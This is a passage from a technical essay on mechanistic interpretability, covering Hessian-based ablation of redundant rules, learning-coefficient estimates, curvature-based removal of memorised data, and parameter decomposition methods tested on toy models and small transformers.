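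The approximation assumes that the gradient is close to zero, which may not hold for a network trained only on mixed images. Such a network can get nearly half of the pure digits wrong, so it is probably not at a minimum of the digit loss, and the gradient term could outweigh the curvature term. The extra training that Vaintrob and Rimsky gave their network brings both pure losses closer to a minimum, where the approximation applies.

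### Finding the top eigenvectors

A network with 95,000 weights has a Hessian with about nine billion entries, which would take up 72 gigabytes. Fortunately, finding the top eigenvectors requires only the product of the Hessian with a vector, and two gradients are enough to estimate that:

$$Hv\approx\frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is the change in the gradient after a tiny step $\varepsilon$ along $v$, divided by $\varepsilon$. Software can also compute the product exactly by differentiating $g^{\top}v$.

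The simplest method that uses these products is power iteration. The experimenter starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, scales it back to length 1 and repeats. If the two largest eigenvalues are 20 and 2, each round multiplies the ratio of the first eigenvector's component to the second's by 10, so five rounds multiply it by 100,000. The Lanczos method combines the vectors from all the rounds to approximate many eigenvectors at once. CharlesR-W used it in *Hessian Dendrograms*, a code project on circuit formation, to find the 200 largest and 200 smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian for a 95,000-weight transformer trained on modular addition.

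Vaintrob and Rimsky estimate that the computation required still grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, whereas the computation for training is roughly proportional to that number. They suggest working on one layer of a large model at a time, but they had not tried this. The choice of layer could matter a good deal. In the transformers studied in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), the sharpest eigenvectors were mostly in the final layer, which turns activations into scores, and the rest were spread over the layers in proportion to each layer's number of weights. With one batch size, the most extreme eigenvectors were in a hidden layer instead. The top eigenvectors might therefore reveal more about how a network outputs an answer than about how it computes it.

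ReLU networks have a further difficulty, because their loss has kinks. A simple example is the loss $\max(0,\,w-x)$ for a single weight $w$, with examples $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any one example, the graph is two straight lines, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. But the average over all examples is $w^2/2$, which has a second derivative of 1. Software that differentiates each example separately and averages the results would compute a second derivative of zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that this problem is general, because automatic differentiation captures only the smooth part of the curvature in ReLU networks. Vaintrob and Rimsky mostly used smooth S-shaped activation functions, which avoid this problem.

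### Breaking one rule and keeping the other

Suppose the experimenter wants to keep rule A and break rule B. Let the rows of a matrix $V$ be the top eigenvectors of the loss on A's pure set, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Let $v$ be a top eigenvector of the loss on B's pure set. Vaintrob and Rimsky then change the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=t\,(I-V^{\top}V)\,v,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $t$ sets the size of the move. The product $V^{\top}Vv$ is the part of $v$ that lies in A's sharp directions. Subtracting it leaves a direction that should still harm B but has little effect on A.

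Two weights, $x$ and $y$, are enough for an example. Let the losses be

$$L_A=10x^2,\qquad L_B=10\,(0.6x+0.8y)^2,$$

so that both are zero at the trained solution, $x=y=0$. A's sharp direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0.6, 0.8). Moving one unit along B's own direction gives $L_A=3.6$ and $L_B=10$, which harms both rules. Removing the overlap with A leaves (0, 0.8), and that move gives $L_A=0$ and $L_B\approx4.1$. B suffers less than before because the move is shorter and no longer points straight up B's steepest slope. A larger $t$ makes up for this.

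| Change to $(x, y)$ | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), along B's direction | 3.6 | 10 |
| (0, 0.8), after removing the overlap with A | 0 | 4.1 |
| (0, 1.25), the same direction with a larger $t$ | 0 | 10 |
| (0.64, −0.48), to break A and keep B | 4.1 | 0 |

The last row comes from applying the formula the other way round. Each rule can be broken without harming the other, although their directions are only 53 degrees apart. As with Saha and colleagues' invertible maps, the directions don't need to be at right angles.

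The directions do need to differ. If B's direction were also (1, 0), subtracting the overlap would leave no direction to move along. If it were (0.99, 0.14), the experimenter would have to move about 7 units to raise B's loss to 10, compared with 1.25 units in the table. Over that distance, the Hessian may no longer describe the loss of a real network.

The experimenter must also decide how many eigenvectors to put in $V$. With too few, the move can still harm A, but too many may remove most of $v$. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026), a method for changing facts in a language model without damaging its other abilities, uses enough eigenvectors to account for a set share of the total curvature. For eigenvalues of 50, 30, 15 and 5, a 90% threshold would protect the first three directions.

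Ikram and colleagues use the same projection as Vaintrob and Rimsky, but apply it to each gradient step of the new training rather than to a single eigenvector. They also have a way round the requirement that the gradient be zero. In place of the ordinary rise in loss, they measure

$$\ell(f_\theta)-\ell(f_{\theta_0})-\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0})^{\top}(f_\theta-f_{\theta_0}),$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ and $f_\theta$ are the network's outputs before and after the change and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of those outputs. Subtracting the last term removes the slope at the starting point, so the curvature is all that remains to second order, even in a network that has not finished training. The same substitution might allow Vaintrob and Rimsky's formula to work on a network trained only on mixed images.

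The edits took effect on Llama 3 8B and other language models, while other abilities fell by less than 1% on average. This is good evidence that projection can protect existing abilities in much larger networks. However, the edits introduced new facts, so the result is not evidence that two rules learned from the same data have separate directions.

### Digits and patterns

Vaintrob and Rimsky's *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* reports two ablation experiments, one that broke the pattern rule and kept the digit rule, and one that did the reverse. Each time, the loss rose steeply on the pure set for the broken rule and hardly at all on the other, and accuracy likewise fell mainly on the broken rule's set. This is a double dissociation in weight space. The results were published only as graphs, so it is hard to say how complete the dissociation was or to compare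 it with the scores of other methods.

The loss on mixed images also rose, to about a tenth of the loss for the broken rule. This surprised the researchers, who had expected to find a direction that broke one redundant rule without affecting the mixed images. They concluded that the rules were not truly redundant, since each gave the network some information the other did not.

Vaintrob later set out the arithmetic behind this in *Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*. If two circuits give independent and well-calibrated evidence, the best way to combine it is to multiply their odds, which a network can do by adding their scores. Two circuits that each give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right answer together give 10,000 to 1. Removing one raises the chance of an error from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but the loss becomes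 about 100 times as large. A circuit can therefore be nearly redundant for accuracy and still lower the loss a lot.

Unlike deleting a rule's output, moving the weights can leave the rule still affecting the prediction. The rise may therefore also come from the damaged pattern rule adding evidence for the wrong labels, which the digit rule then has to outweigh.

Vaintrob and Rimsky claim independence only for the top directions. They also argue that their ablation damages every smaller circuit within the unwanted rule by a comparable amount, leaving no hidden part that might act on unusual inputs. Their graphs do not show this. If a rule depends on about 100 directions, moving the weights along one of them could ruin its answers but leave most of its circuits intact, and moving the weights back would restore the rule completely.

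### Why one Hessian cannot be sorted into two rules

So far the experimenter has had a pure set for each rule. Vaintrob and Rimsky found that, without these sets, they could not separate the rules by computing the Hessian on the ordinary training data and sorting its top eigenvectors into one group per rule. The directions that broke one rule and kept the other had high curvature on the mixed images, comparable to the top ten or so eigenvalues, but they did not appear to be eigenvectors of the mixed Hessian.

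The two-weight example shows how that can happen. If the combined loss is simply $L_A+L_B$, its Hessian is

$$H=20\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 32 and 8, with eigenvectors of about (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89). Moving one unit along the first raises both losses to 8, and moving one unit along the second raises both to 2. Since moving along either eigenvector affects the two rules equally, we cannot assign either one to A or B.

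Eigenvectors of a Hessian with different eigenvalues are always at right angles, while the directions of the rules usually are not. Even when two rules are at right angles, the Hessian cannot identify their directions if they are equally sharp, because every direction in the plane they span is then an eigenvector.

A better sorting method would not help either, because different pairs of rules can produce the same combined Hessian. In the example, one rule with an eigenvalue of 32 along (0.89, 0.45) and another with an eigenvalue of 8 along (−0.45, 0.89) would give the same matrix as A and B. The experimenter needs more information, which could come from separate datasets or from the shape of the loss farther from the minimum.

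Farther from the trained solution, the two rules can be told apart in the loss of the digit-and-pattern network. Vaintrob and Rimsky describe "sloped canyons" in the loss, one for each rule. Along the floor of a canyon, one rule works and the other is broken, and moving sideways raises the loss. The floor slopes down towards the trained solution, where the canyons merge into a single bowl.

If the rules had been perfectly redundant, the canyon floors would have been flat. An example is the loss $x^2y^2$, where $x$ measures the damage to one rule and $y$ the damage to the other. This loss is zero as long as either rule is intact. All its second derivatives are zero at $x=y=0$, so the Hessian there would give no information about either rule.

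### Searching without a pure set for each rule

Vaintrob and Rimsky first tried an intermediate problem, in which the experimenter knows one rule and wants to find the other. They took the pattern rule as known and searched for a way to break it to reach the digit rule. This worked reasonably well, though less well than having both pure sets. They did not publish the steps.

The researchers developed a method called sphere search for cases where neither rule is known. A second neural network, built on top of the first, pushes the weights away from the trained solution along selected directions taken from the Hessian. At first the damage spreads over several circuits. Beyond some distance, one circuit should break while the others survive, and the experimenter can then use the broken network to find the directions that belong to that circuit.

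An invented example shows why one circuit might break like this. Suppose that moving the weights a distance $d$ in a circuit's direction adds $d^4/(1+d^4)$ to the loss. Slight damage then adds very little, and so does further damage to a circuit that is already broken. Suppose also that there are two circuits, with directions at right angles, and that the search must keep the weights at a fixed distance from the start. At a distance of 0.45, splitting the damage equally adds 0.020 to the loss, compared with 0.039 for putting it all on one circuit. At a distance of 2, splitting it adds 1.6 and concentrating it adds 0.94. A search for the lowest loss would switch from damaging both circuits to breaking one at a distance of about 1.2.

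They tested sphere search on modular addition, in a network with four frequency circuits. All four circles were still recognisable in the first layer after 10 units of deformation, but one had broken after 15, and they could extract its directions. They expected further deformation to damage the broken circuit more and eventually lead to another stable arrangement.

This is the strongest claim in their work, because the search used no labelled guesses about the rules. But they could recognise the result only because they already knew that the circuits were circles and which projections would show them. With an unknown task, an experimenter would also have to work out what the broken part did. The circuits in modular addition are also unusually alike, and it is unclear whether the search would find the less fragile of two unequal rules. Vaintrob and Rimsky had promising but inconclusive results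 on the digit-and-pattern network. They thought sphere search was the part of their work least likely to carry over to large models.

They promised fuller accounts of the independence test and sphere search. They later published their findings about the canyons and a separate study of modular addition, but neither promised account seems to have appeared. One reader of the original post asked in the comments whether an explanation of sphere search had ever come out, and got no reply. Without the details, nobody can properly check or repeat the unsupervised result.

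### Measuring complexity away from the quadratic bowl

The separate study concerned the learning coefficient, which measures how many weights, in effect, a network must get right to solve a task. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models whose best solutions are not isolated points. Suppose someone picks weights at random near a solution. The chance that their loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as

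$$P(\text{loss}<\delta)\propto\delta^{\,d/2}$$

as $\delta$ gets smaller, and $d$ is the effective number of weights that must be right. (Some definitions use $d/2$ as the coefficient.)

For the loss $10x^2$ with two weights $x$ and $y$, only $x$ has to be close to zero, so $d$ is 1. For $10x^2+10y^2$, both weights have to be close to zero, so $d$ is 2. Counting the sharp directions of the Hessian gives the same answers in both cases. For $x^2y^2$, the Hessian count at the origin is 0, but $d$ is 1, apart from a logarithmic factor, because at least one of the weights still has to be close to zero.

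The distinction matters for networks with several circuits. If every circuit is necessary, the Hessian count rises in proportion to the number of circuits. If any one of them could be removed without harm, the count may be zero, and the learning coefficient can stay at the value for a single circuit, however many the network has.

To estimate the coefficient, Vaintrob and Rimsky let the weights wander around the trained solution $\theta^*$, taking small gradient steps with added noise. They then compared the average loss $\bar L$ along the way with the loss at the start:

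$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\big(\bar L-L(\theta^*)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. In an example run, Panickssery and Vaintrob, in *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, use 3,000 steps. (Rimsky now publishes as Nina Panickssery.)

The estimates for addition modulo $p$ rose almost linearly with $p$, at about $8p$. Their theory predicted $4p$ for a single circuit, so they suspect that the wandering weights stayed close to solutions that use at least two circuits. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on a table of random answers, which it could only memorise. Those estimates grew roughly with the square of $p$ and, up to $p=25$, closely followed the number of training examples, $0.8p^2$, apart from a constant difference. At $p=25$, $8p$ is 200 and $0.8p^2$ is 500.

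For $p=53$, the largest prime tested, different training runs produced between 4 and 7 circuits, yet the estimates of the learning coefficient were all within about 10% of each other. A count of sharp Hessian directions that grew in proportion to the number of circuits would be 75% larger for seven circuits than for four. The learning coefficient therefore seems to distinguish a general rule from memorisation, but an experimenter cannot use it to find how many versions of the general rule a network contains, or where they are.

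Vaintrob and Rimsky expected this independence from the number of circuits to hold only over a middle range of weight decay. The estimates were noisier when training had not fully converged. But estimates made during training followed the loss on unseen sums, even though they used only the training sums, so they could be used to detect when the network began to generalise. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) have since used the learning coefficient to study grokking as a change between competing solutions.

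### Memorised examples are sharp one by one and flat on average

A single Hessian can be more useful when one of the two rules is a collection of memorised answers. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, start from earlier findings that the loss on a memorised example is very sensitive to the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that, as memorisation begins, the loss has higher curvature on the training images that an image generator copies than on those it does not.

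The sharp direction is different for each memorised example, though. Suppose a network has 1,000 training examples and has memorised one of them. The loss on that example has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other example uses, and the loss on every example has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature is 0.1 along the first direction and 1 along the second, so the memorised example's direction is ten times flatter than the shared one. Sorting directions by their average curvature should therefore put shared mechanisms at the top and memorised answers near the bottom.

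Merullo and colleagues tested this on networks far too large for an exact Hessian. They used K-FAC, which approximates the curvature for one weight matrix $W$ at a time:

$$F_W\approx\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}].$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations entering the matrix, $g$ is the gradient at its output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The symbol $\otimes$ combines the two small matrices into one large one, which the computer never has to build. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have two million in total.

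If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of the first small matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of the second with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then $u_iv_j^{\top}$ is a direction in the space of $W$ with curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The weight matrix is a sum of such directions:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j.$$

They kept the sharpest terms, up to a chosen share of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. This removes the weights' existing components in the flat directions, whereas Vaintrob and Rimsky's formula damages a rule by pushing the weights along that rule's direction.

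They first tried it on an image classifier that had learned wrong labels for 10% of its training images:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels reproduced from memory | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| True labels given for those images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The classifier had memorised the wrong labels but could still recognise most of the images once the memorised answers were gone. This resembles two competing rules, one of which had masked the other.

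In the language model OLMo-2 7B, the edit cut exact recitation of memorised passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, it cut recitation to 16.1%, while a weight mask trained to remove memorised passages left it at 60.0%, so the curvature method generalised much better to text it had not targeted. The edit made ordinary prediction somewhat worse, raising perplexity, a measure of error, from 19.0 to 22.8. Computing the curvature requires no labels, but Merullo and colleagues used examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

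The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on tests of logical reasoning, 74–86% on recalling facts and only 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may depend on memorised sums or on precise general mechanisms that few examples use. Average curvature cannot distinguish these, because a direction that matters for few examples is flat in either case.

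The results on facts fit this reading. Accuracy hardly changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies, the rarest kind tested. In the digit-and-pattern task, the network memorises each pattern's label but sees the pattern with many different digits. How flat the pattern rule looked would depend on how many training images shared each pattern, so a method that removes flat directions might or might not remove the rule.

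In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) checked the basic result with exact curvature matrices for each layer of a small image network. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training data, so the network could only memorise them. Keeping only the 45 sharpest directions of the first layer preserved almost all the accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated them. An experimenter who examined only the last layer would have concluded that the network did not separate memorised answers from general ones.

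In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they computed the curvature using only correctly labelled images, the sharpest directions across the whole network favoured the true task. When they used a sample of all the training data, this separation disappeared across the whole network but remained in some individual layers. The clearer separation required knowing which labels were wrong, much as Vaintrob and Rimsky's most reliable results required a pure set for each rule.

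## Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition needs neither pure sets nor knowledge of which labels are wrong. It starts from the idea that a network doesn't use all its machinery on every input, so it should be possible to separate the machinery that only some inputs need. It writes the network's full list of weights $\theta$ as a sum,

$$\theta \approx P_1+P_2+\dots+P_C,$$

where each $P_c$ is a list as long as $\theta$ itself. These lists are parameter components, and each should do one job. On any given input, a few of them should be enough to produce the network's output, and an experimenter should be able to ablate the others without changing it.

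Splitting the weights into components offers a way around superposition. Even when features overlap in the activations, removing the weights that write and read one feature can leave the others intact.

### Faithful, minimal and simple

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first of these methods. The method trains components to be faithful, minimal and simple, using one loss for each requirement, while the original network stays frozen.

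Components are faithful if they add up to the original weights. With $N$ weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}}=\frac1N\Big\|\theta-\sum_c P_c\Big\|^2.$$

They are minimal if each input needs few of them. For each input $x$, the method estimates how much every component matters to the output, using the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It adds up only the components with the highest estimates to get a reduced network $\kappa(x)$, and penalises the difference between the two networks' outputs:

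$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimal}}=D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big).$$

The experimenter sets the number of components to keep, usually as a total for each batch of inputs. The method is called attribution-based decomposition because it uses gradient estimates.

Components are simple if they involve little machinery. The simplest kind of weight matrix has rank one, which means that it reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. Any matrix is a sum of such pieces, and its singular values $\lambda_m$ are the strengths of the pieces in the most economical sum. The third loss adds up powers of these values over every matrix $l$ in the components kept for that input:

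$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}}=\sum_{c\ \text{kept}}\ \sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p},\qquad 0<p<1.$$

With $p=0.5$, one piece of strength 1 adds 1 to the loss, while two pieces of strength 0.5 add 1.41, so the loss tends to be lower for components that have low rank. It also tends to be lower for components that are zero in most layers.

All three requirements are necessary. A single component containing the whole network would be faithful but not simple. Making every weight its own component would be faithful and simple, but each input would need a huge number of components. The losses can conflict, so the experimenter has to decide how much each one counts.

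### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues' five-feature model shows what a correct answer looks like. Its output is

$$\hat x=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b),$$

where $W$ has two rows and five columns. Column $w_c$ is the direction that stores feature $c$, and the columns form a pentagon. The encoder $W$ writes the features into two dimensions, and the decoder $W^\top$ reads them back out.

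Suppose that each column has length 1 and each entry of $b$ is −0.31. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the five totals before adding $b$ are

$$1,\quad 0.309,\quad -0.809,\quad -0.809,\quad 0.309.$$

After adding $b$ and applying the ReLU, the first output is 0.69 and the others are zero. Deleting columns 2 to 5 from both the encoder and the decoder changes the totals to 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, but the outputs stay exactly the same. Halving column 2 instead also leaves the outputs unchanged, because its total of 0.155 is still too small to get past the ReLU. Deleting column 1 makes every output zero.

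The natural components are therefore the five columns,

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{5}w_c\,e_c^{\top},$$

where $e_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. They add up to $W$, each has rank one, and an input normally needs only the columns of the features it contains. Ordinary matrix factorisation can't find them. Singular value decomposition, for example, splits a matrix into at most as many pieces as its rank, which here is two.

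Braun and colleagues measured the angle between each true column and the best-matching column in the components. The average cosine was 0.998, where 1 means the directions are identical. In a larger model with 40 features in 10 dimensions, it was 0.996. But the recovered columns were too short, at 89% of the true length in the small model and 94% in the large one.

They suspect that interference between features caused this. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the total for feature 2 is 0.618, and the model outputs about 0.31 for feature 2 even though it is absent. To reproduce that error, a component for feature 1 or 3 must also learn a little of column 2. Training on the small model was also brittle and worked only after they changed how they calculated the attributions.

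### More functions than neurons

Their second toy model has 100 input features and one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons. The target for each feature is $y_i=x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A residual connection adds the input to the hidden layer's output, so the neurons only have to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$. Fifty neurons could compute 50 of these functions exactly and leave out the other 50. The trained network did better than that, and it appeared to share its neurons among all 100 features. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than the more common "computation in superposition" because they could not establish that the two were the same.

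The decomposition found a component for each of the 100 features, and each component used the same neurons for its feature as the original network did. To test the components, half of them were ablated at a time. The output barely changed when the components for the features present in the input were kept, but the error was much larger when they were removed. However, some components also contributed to the computation for a second feature, and ablating them harmed both.

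They then divided the 50 neurons between two layers. The components used neurons in both layers and again mostly matched single features, though more of them matched two features than before.

The method had three practical weaknesses. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the 130 components used for the one-layer model take 130 times the memory. The experimenter has to choose how many components each batch should use, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Finally, gradients can give a wrong estimate of a component's effect. For example, if an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, a small change to its weights has almost no effect, although removing them could have a large one.

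### Rebuilding gradients instead of weights

Three months later, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, proposed splitting up the gradients of individual examples instead of the weights. For each input $x_i$, they take the output $y_r$ of another randomly chosen input and calculate the gradient

$$G_i=\nabla_\theta D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_r\big),$$

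which gives the direction in weight space that most quickly increases the difference between the two outputs. They then learn a set of directions in weight space, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild each example's gradient. If two inputs depend on different circuits, their gradients should need different directions. Like the Hessian methods, this uses the shape of the loss near the trained weights, but it requires only first derivatives and no pure sets.

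The learned directions don't have to add up to the weights, and their signs are arbitrary. An experimenter therefore can't ablate a circuit by subtracting its direction, and has to move the weights along it instead.

Chrisman and colleagues tested the method on four toy models:

| Task | What the directions matched | Gradient left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | One feature each | 19% |
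| Ten outputs, each a weighted sum of ten inputs | One input each | 6.4% |
| Thirty inputs that occur in six groups of five | One group each | – |
| The squares of five inputs, through four hidden layers | One input each | 32% |

In the second model, the directions also revealed the task's hidden coefficients, with an $r^2$ of 0.92. In the third, two of the eight directions supplied went unused, which is encouraging because the experimenters hadn't given the method the number of groups. The large error in the fourth probably comes from letting each example use only 10% of the five directions, which is half a direction on average.

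Moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the output of the matching feature, even in the fourth model, although large moves began to affect other features' outputs. In one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories, many directions corresponded to recognisable patterns, such as "Once upon" before "a", but 40% of the gradient was unexplained. In a layer of an image classifier, 23% of the gradient was unexplained, and many of the directions were harder to interpret.

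The method assumes that a gradient at the trained weights indicates what a circuit does farther from those weights. Attribution in the first method had the same weakness, which Chrisman and colleagues list as an unresolved challenge.

### Masking rank-one pieces at random

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three weaknesses of the first method. To save memory, they split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

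$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a subcomponent of it needs only 2,000 numbers. Since every subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single layer, the simplicity loss is no longer necessary. The number of subcomponents $C$ can exceed the rank of the matrix, which allows superposition.

They replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations. For each subcomponent, a small extra network predicts its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that says how necessary the subcomponent is for input $x$. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask,

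$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. If its importance is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and if it is 0, anything from 0 to 1. The masked network must still give the original output, and a further loss pushes every importance down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}=D\big(f(x\,|\,W'),\,f(x\,|\,W)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimal}}=\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p.$$

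Here $W'$ contains the masked matrices. A similar loss masks one layer at a time, and the faithfulness loss is the same as before. The experimenter no longer has to specify how many subcomponents an input should use, but the result now depends on the coefficient of the minimality loss. When this coefficient was too low, several subcomponents responded to the same feature, and when it was too high, the masked network no longer reproduced the original output.

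Random masks catch errors that simply deleting every unimportant subcomponent would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one changes the answer, so neither is unused. A worse case is a decomposition that invents a separate component for every training example, each designed to give the right output for that example alone. This decomposition has nothing to do with how the network works, yet it would pass a test that deleted all the other components. Random masks leave many of those components partly switched on, and their combined effect would ruin the output.

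To see whether the method invents unnecessary parts, Bushnaq and colleagues added an identity matrix to the five-feature model:

$$\hat x=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}I\,Wx+b).$$

The 2 by 2 matrix $I$ passes both hidden values on unchanged. One might expect the method to split it five ways, with a piece for each feature. The obvious piece for feature $c$ is $w_cw_c^{\top}$, which passes on only the part of the activations that lies along $w_c$. But for a regular pentagon with columns of length 1,

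$$\sum_{c=1}^{5}w_cw_c^{\top}=2.5\,I,$$

so the pieces add up to two and a half times too much. Multiplying each by 0.4 corrects the sum, but then a piece used alone passes on only 40% of its feature. Five such pieces can't be both faithful and minimal.

The method found two subcomponents for $I$, the fewest that can add up to a matrix of rank two, and almost every input needs both. Many different pairs add up to $I$, so the two have no separate meanings and together form one component. The method also found five subcomponents for $W$, one for each feature. The decoder is the encoder transposed, so both use the same five, making seven subcomponents in all. Bushnaq and colleagues had allowed 20 for each matrix, and the rest shrank to almost nothing.

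The attribution-based method failed on this model. Where both methods worked, the newer one was more accurate, and it nearly eliminated the shrinkage:

| Model | Attribution: cosine | Attribution: length | Stochastic: cosine | Stochastic: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
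| 40 in 10, with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

On the compressed computation model, both methods split the matrix that leads into the hidden layer into 100 parts, one per feature, but they disagreed on the matrix that leads out of it. The attribution-based method found about 100 parts there. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were active together on most inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component of rank 50. They think the attribution-based result was wrong because of a badly chosen number of active components. They got similar results when they spread the neurons over two layers, and also with 51 neurons over three layers and 102 features, which the attribution-based method could not handle.

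### What the compressed computation model computes

Researchers call these "ground truth" tests because they are supposed to know the right answer in advance, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't know it for the outgoing matrix. They had thought the matrix could have either 100 parts or a single large one, and they relied on the decomposition itself to choose between them.

The problem turned out to be more serious than that. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, whose first version dates from June 2025, found that the network had an unintended source of help. The model stores its 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles, but not exactly, so the residual connection leaks a little of each feature into the others. The neurons must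 make up for the leak, and they are in effect learning

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the mixing.

For comparison, they calculated the loss of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the others. When an ignored feature is present, its value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the average squared error is

$$\tfrac12\int_0^1x^2\,dx=\tfrac16.$$

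Half the features have this error and half have none, which gives an average of 0.083. The original network had beaten this baseline, but when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer did. A network trained with mixing also went straight back to the baseline when they continued its training without mixing. As they increased the mixing from zero, the loss fell steadily up to a point. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 strongest directions of the mixing matrix, which suggests that the mixing determined the solution, though they could not fully explain how.

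The decompositions may still describe this network's weights correctly, since the components used the same neurons as the network. But they are not evidence that the methods can separate 100 functions computed by 50 neurons. Even the 100 parts of the incoming matrix are weak evidence, because each feature enters the network along its own direction. A decomposition can therefore split that matrix by feature whenever the network reads all 100 features, whatever the neurons then compute.

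A small change to the training produces a network that does seem to compute all 100 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of the square. (Heimersheim also worked on both the original model and the critique of it.) The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.125, so the usual loss favours ignoring one feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so the new loss favours spreading the error across both.

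Their network learned only half the features with the usual loss, but learned all 100 about equally well with the new one. Its loss was then 28 times lower than that of a network that handles only half the features. Every power they tried above 2 had a similar effect.

The experimenters also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature switches on its own combination of five to seven neurons, which serves as its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The network then uses its output weights to identify which codeword is active. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length, the network's strongest output was always the second feature. A simplified version of the network, built from the codewords and three numbers, had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network.

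Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use this network as a new test for decomposition methods. The test will be harder because the codewords overlap and the right answer comes from an independent analysis. It doesn't make the earlier results more reliable, because they came from a different network.

### Small transformers

Transformers pose a further problem because the same word can matter in one position and not in another. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) therefore gives the network that predicts causal importance access to the other positions in the text.

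The first network decomposed was a two-layer transformer trained on a simple copying task. Each sequence contains a special symbol twice, once at a random place and once at the end, and the network must output the token that followed its first appearance. This takes two steps. The first layer stores, at that token's position, the information that the special symbol came before it. The second layer uses this information to locate the token from the final position and copy it to the output.

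Each layer has query, key and value matrices. Queries and keys determine which positions attend to which, and values determine what information moves between them. The decomposition used one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the last value matrix. That matrix needs more than one direction because it has to carry the identity of the copied token, which can be any of 128.

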